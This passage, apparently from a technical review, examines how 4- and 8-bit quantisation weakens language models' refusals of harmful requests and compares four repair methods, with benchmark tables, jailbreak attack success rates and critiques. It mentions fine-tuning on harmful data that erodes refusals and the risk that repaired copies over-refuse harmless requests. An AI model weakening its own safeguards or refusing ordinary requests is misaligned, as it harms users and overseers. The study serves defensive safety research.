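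The original evidence concerns general ability. Dettmers and colleagues averaged MMLU scores over models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and got 53.1% for NF4 with double quantisation, 53.0% for 16 bits and 52.2% for an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. The first score reflects the combined effect of NF4 and double quantisation. They separated the two only on five multiple-choice reasoning tests, where double quantisation made little difference.

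A rough calculation suggests that the effect on refusals should usually be small. In the example block of eight weights, NF4's rounding errors are about 6% as large as the weights themselves, measured by root mean square. Suppose double quantisation leaves the block's scale 1% too high. Every weight is then a further 1% too large. If the two kinds of error are independent, the variance of the total error rises by

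$$\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx 3\%$$

Kaya's results suggest that the shift in the refusal rate grows roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. If so, where 4-bit rounding moves the rate by 6 points, the scale errors might typically move it by 1 point in either direction. This estimate assumes that refusals are no more sensitive to scale errors than to ordinary rounding errors, which nobody has checked.

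Rounding the scales can do a lot of damage when training has stored the behaviour in them. When Li and colleagues trained the scales at high precision and rounded them only at the merge, accuracy fell by 27.5 points. This is an extreme case because the scales held everything the model had learned, whereas ordinary preference tuning changes the weights.

Newer formats make the effect of compressing the scales harder to isolate. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights and one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, so compression can't be switched off. With NF4, the bitsandbytes library makes it optional, so a researcher could compare the two settings on an existing chat model without any training.

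## Can alignment be kept or restored when a model is quantised?

A developer whose 4-bit copy refuses too few harmful requests can switch to 8 bits, which takes nearly twice the memory. Other remedies change how the weights are rounded, keep the most important weights at 16 bits, or train the copy again after quantisation.

### Steering the rounding

Ordinary quantisation objectives have no term for the changes that preference tuning made. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) add one in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*. Their method, which they later renamed contrastive alignment quantisation, pulls the quantised model towards the tuned model and pushes it away from the untuned one.

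It relies on a property of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$XW = (XT)(T^{-1}W)$$

so inserting $T$ leaves a layer's output unchanged before rounding. It does change the numbers that get rounded, and therefore the rounding errors. An existing method, OSTQuant, learns such matrices to keep the errors small. Wee and colleagues learn them with a different loss and then round with GPTQ. At each position in the calibration text, they compare the next-token probabilities of the tuned model, the untuned model and the quantised copy $Q$:

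$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_Q\big]_{\text{top}} - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{untuned}}\,\|\,p_Q\big]_{\text{diff}}$$

The first term covers the 500 tokens that the tuned model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities tuning changed most. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the push. The method needs both 16-bit models and 128 samples of Wikipedia text, but no safety data. The matrices can mostly be merged into the weights, so they add little or no computation when the model runs.

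The appendix wrongly argues that a simpler version of this loss, with $\alpha = 1$ and every token included, is lowest when the copy matches the tuned model exactly. Suppose only two tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. The tuned model gives them 60% and 40%, and the untuned model gives them 50% each. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities are proportional to 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225 and 0.4 − 0.375 = 0.025, or 90% and 10%. A copy can therefore lower its loss by exaggerating what tuning changed. If the untuned model had given compliance 70%, the loss would keep falling as the copy's probability of complying approached zero.

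This may be why perplexity reached about 69,000 when Wee and colleagues applied the loss to every token with $\alpha = 1$. Restricting it to 500 tokens kept perplexity at 8.4. The table compares their method with OSTQuant, the best of the ordinary methods they tried, with 4-bit weights and activations. The safety score is accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, and the general ability score is average accuracy on 11 other tests.

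| Model | Safety, 16-bit | Safety, OSTQuant | Safety, alignment-aware | General ability, OSTQuant | General ability, alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The method recovered about half of the safety score that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. The gains on the other three models were under one point, and general ability fell slightly in each. Small changes in settings also mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the safety score by 0.6 points, and raising it to 0.75 added 2.0. The reported setting scored best of the five tried on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

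SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can identify safe answers, and Kharinaev's audit found that such questions only weakly predict whether a model refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also plot attack success rates, on which their method again does best, but they do so for only one model, Qwen2-7B.

### Losses that English tests miss

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* measured how much quantisation harms safety before proposing a remedy. It gave 315 harmful requests in each of English, Korean and Arabic to Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, running each request three times. An AI judge labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or unintelligible). The table shows the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

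| Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (8-bit, dynamic) | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| LLM.int8() (8-bit, dynamic) | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit, static; Llama and Qwen only) | +0.1 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| AWQ (4-bit, static) | −0.4 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| GPTQ (4-bit, static) | −1.4 | −7.4 | −9.0 |

Testing these 4-bit copies only in English would have missed most of the loss. But fewer safe replies did not always mean more harmful ones. With GPTQ in Arabic, Llama's safe replies fell by 16.5 points and its unsafe replies by 6.1, while invalid replies rose by 22.8, which means that copy had become worse at Arabic. Gemma's GPTQ copy shows a clearer loss of alignment in Korean, where safe replies fell by 7.0 points and unsafe ones rose by 5.7.

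Static methods fix their scales in advance, while dynamic ones set activation scales as the model runs. The study concludes that dynamic quantisation is more stable, but both of its dynamic methods use 8 bits and two of its three static ones use 4. SmoothQuant, the static 8-bit method, did nearly as well as the dynamic ones in English and Korean. The number of bits therefore explains the difference in stability at least as well as the choice between static and dynamic scales.

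The study left out the version of Gemma quantised with SmoothQuant because it produced nonsense. The AI judge marked 99.8% of its English replies invalid, yet the automatic classifiers in two other tests counted every reply as a successful attack. An attack success rate of 100% can therefore come from a broken model, so a sudden rise is a good reason to read some of the replies.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

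The study's remedy is to find the weights that matter most for safety and fairness and leave them unrounded. It gives each weight $\theta$ a score:

$$S(\theta) = \big[I_{\text{fair}}(\theta) - \beta I_{\text{text}}(\theta)\big] + \big[I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta I_{\text{chat}}(\theta)\big]$$

Each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss, which estimates how much the loss changes when that weight changes. The study computes the four losses on 128 examples each of paired stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, Wikipedia text, harmful requests from AdvBench, and ordinary instructions. Subtracting the second and fourth terms lowers the score of weights that matter mainly for general ability. In the main tests, $\beta$ is 1, and the 60% of weights with the highest scores stay at 16 bits while AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

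Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits gives up much of the memory that quantising saves. If the rounded weights take 4.5 bits each, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 11.4 bits, against about 8.5 for an ordinary 8-bit copy. Protecting only 20% would bring the average down to 6.8 bits. On Llama, protecting 20% still lowered the attack success rate on two English tests below the original model's, but SafetyBench accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 73.8%.

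The largest reported gains are in Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Korean, 16-bit | Korean, AWQ | Korean, protected | Arabic, 16-bit | Arabic, AWQ | Arabic, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

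The protected Llama did 51 points better than the original in Korean and 57 points better in Arabic. Leaving weights unrounded can't easily explain these gains, because it should bring a copy closer to its original. The judge found 58% of the original's Korean replies invalid, but at most 34% of the protected copy's can have been invalid, because 66% were safe. A difference in the prompt format or generation settings seems a more likely cause of the gains. Running the 16-bit original through exactly the same code would test this.

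Gemma's results on Do-Not-Answer, an English set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, look more like restored alignment. AWQ raised the attack success rate from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protection lowered it to 6.6%.

The choice of score seems to matter less than the study suggests. The study compared its new score with an older one, SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. With 20% of Llama's weights protected, SNIP gave a lower attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%), while the new score gave a lower rate on another test (6.7% against 9.3%). The new score also did better on the two fairness tests.

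### Training the copy to prefer the original's replies

In 2024 Lee and colleagues used DPO to repair the damage from token flipping. They treated the 16-bit model's reply to each prompt as the chosen response and the quantised model's reply as the rejected one, so nobody had to label the pairs. They aimed to improve conversation and did not try to restore refusals.

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of pair to restore safety with Q-resafe. Both versions of the model answer a set of prompts, and the 16-bit reply always counts as the better one. DPO then trains the quantised copy on these pairs, with the unrepaired copy as its reference. The training uses adapters, and a mask $M$ limits which weights they can change:

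$$\hat{W} = \hat{W}_0 + \mathrm{round}\big(M \odot L_1L_2\big)$$

Here $\hat{W}_0$ is the matrix of quantised weights, $L_1L_2$ is the adapter's contribution, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $M$ is 1 for the weights with the highest SNIP scores and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues recalculate $M$ every 1,000 steps because the set of critical weights shifts during training.

With harmless prompts from UltraChat, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 1.8%, compared with 42.3% for QLoRA and 0.3% for the 16-bit original. The repair was less complete at lower precision, leaving rates of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The next table shows Chen and colleagues' results when they changed the share of weights that training could update. MT-Bench is a score out of 10 that GPT-4 gives for ordinary conversation.

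| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Chen and colleagues update only critical weights to protect the copy's usefulness, but the copy became both safer and more useful as they updated more weights. In this test, the mask's only benefit was to save up to 0.9 hours of computing with little loss of safety. Ordinary DPO also matched Q-resafe in repairing a QLoRA model, with an attack success rate of 2.4%, while supervised fine-tuning left the rate at 26.9%. The repair therefore seems to come mostly from the preference pairs. They may also do more than restore the original's behaviour, since the 16-bit model scored only 6.65 on MT-Bench.

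For AWQ copies, Chen and colleagues skipped DPO and kept the critical weights at 16 bits. In the sampling setting where plain 4-bit AWQ did worst, this cut Llama's attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 25.1%. If they kept their default share of 60%, this copy too would be larger than an 8-bit one.

### Repairing fine-tuning damage during quantisation

An aligned model can end up refusing less after a company fine-tunes it for a task on data that includes some harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantisation to restore the refusals, since the company will probably quantise the model anyway.

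They first run harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer they train a probe, a simple linear classifier that separates the two kinds of prompt by the layer's average activation $h$. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the probes work for any later fine-tuned version. They then quantise the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, learning how to scale its weights and activations and where to clip extreme weights. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any change in the layer's output. For harmful prompts, it is

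$$\lambda \log\big(1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}\big)$$

where $w$ and $b$ define the probe, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the repair. With $\lambda = 1$, a harmful prompt on the probe's boundary has a loss of 0.69, and one that is 3 units inside the harmful side has a loss of 0.05. Quantisation therefore pushes harmful prompts back to where the aligned model would have placed them. The method needs harmful prompts but no examples of good refusals.

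Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on a subset of AdvBench. The rival defences act before quantisation and were tested on models that had not been quantised.

| Harmful share of the data | Fine-tuned, no defence | Best rival defence | Q-realign, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
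| 5% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 19.6% | 11.0% |

The repair took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory, while the fine-tuning itself took 14.5 GPU hours. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.7 points. With 10% harmful data, the method also cut the rate of harmful replies from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points and 1.5 points, respectively.

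These results don't measure damage from rounding, because the main tests include no ordinary 8-bit copy of the fine-tuned model. Earlier studies suggest that such a copy would behave much like the unquantised version, and errors from 8-bit rounding also seem too small to restore so many refusals. The learned clipping probably accounts for much of the recovery, since it can change a large weight by far more than a rounding step. Q-realign is better understood as a safety repair that takes little compute and produces a quantised model than as a way to make quantisation safer.

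### What counts as correct behaviour

The methods have different targets, so a copy that one of them counts as repaired could be a failure by the standards of another.

| Method | What it treats as correct | What it needs besides the model to be quantised | Formats in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-aware quantisation | The tuned model, exaggerated away from the untuned one | The untuned model and 128 text samples | 4-bit weights and activations |
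| Critical weight protection | The 16-bit model's own weights | 128 examples from each of four datasets | AWQ with 60% of weights at 16 bits |
| Q-resafe | The 16-bit model's replies | Prompts | 2- to 8-bit copies |
| Q-realign | How the aligned model separated harmful from harmless prompts before fine-tuning | That aligned model and both kinds of prompt | 8-bit weights and activations |

A method that copies the 16-bit model also copies its faults, including any that came from bad preference data. On SafetyBench's questions about offensive language, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.4% correctly before tuning and 56.8% afterwards. The alignment-aware quantised copy scored 55.5%, so it kept the weakness that tuning had introduced.

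Q-resafe's rule for labelling pairs could do more harm, because the 16-bit reply, which it marks as preferred, is not always the safer one. When only one version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with one of Kaya's new jailbreak prompts, it was the 16-bit original four times out of five. Preference pairs built from those prompts would mostly train the copy to give the harmful reply. The copy would behave more like its original, which would improve alignment retention, but it would be less safe. For Qwen2.5-3B, where Kaya's 4-bit copy was the more harmful version, about a third of such pairs would still favour the more harmful reply. A developer could avoid this by having a judge compare the two replies and discarding pairs in which the 16-bit one is more harmful.

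Q-realign does not copy the fine-tuned model, so it can remove faults that fine-tuning introduced. It still depends on the earlier aligned model. If poor coverage in the preference data left that model unable to recognise some kind of harmful request, its activations may contain little information the probe can use.

Only Chen and colleagues come close to varying the quality of the repair data. With UltraChat prompts, the repaired Llama's attack success rate was 1.5 points above the 16-bit original's. The gap was 13.3 points with the dataset that teaches absolute obedience and 13.6 with directly harmful examples. For Gemma, the gaps were 0.9, 5.5 and 1.8 points, in the same order. Poor repair data can therefore leave a quantised copy less safe. But the datasets also differ in size and subject, and the models trained for obedience were tested with a different system prompt. None of the main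 experiments for the four methods reverses a known share of preference labels, so they can't show how much labelling error a repair can tolerate.

### Over-refusal, unfamiliar prompts and other formats

The main results for all four methods omit refusals of harmless requests, and tests of knowledge, mathematics or ordinary conversation might not reveal that a repaired copy refuses too much. The risk is greatest for the two methods that push a copy beyond the original model. Alignment-aware quantisation rewards a copy for exaggerating the original's behaviour, and Q-realign could move a harmless question that sounds dangerous towards the harmful side if its harmless training prompts include nothing similar. Running XSTest before and after the repair would be an easy way to check for excessive refusals.

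Some of the tests rely on prompts that the method has not already used. Critical weight protection uses AdvBench to choose which weights to protect, then tests the quantised models on other sets of requests. Alignment-aware quantisation uses only Wikipedia text before its safety tests. Q-resafe's test with directly harmful data is less independent, because its repair examples and test requests both come from AdvBench.

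No model in these studies has more than 13 billion parameters. Q-resafe covers the widest range of formats. Critical weight protection was also tested with GPTQ, but only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the attack success rate from 15.0% to 13.7%. Wee and colleagues say they have not yet tested their method with weight-only quantisation, which is how most people run models on their own computers. None of the main tests used GGUF files, so someone who downloads a Q4_K_M file has no direct evidence that any of these repairs would help.
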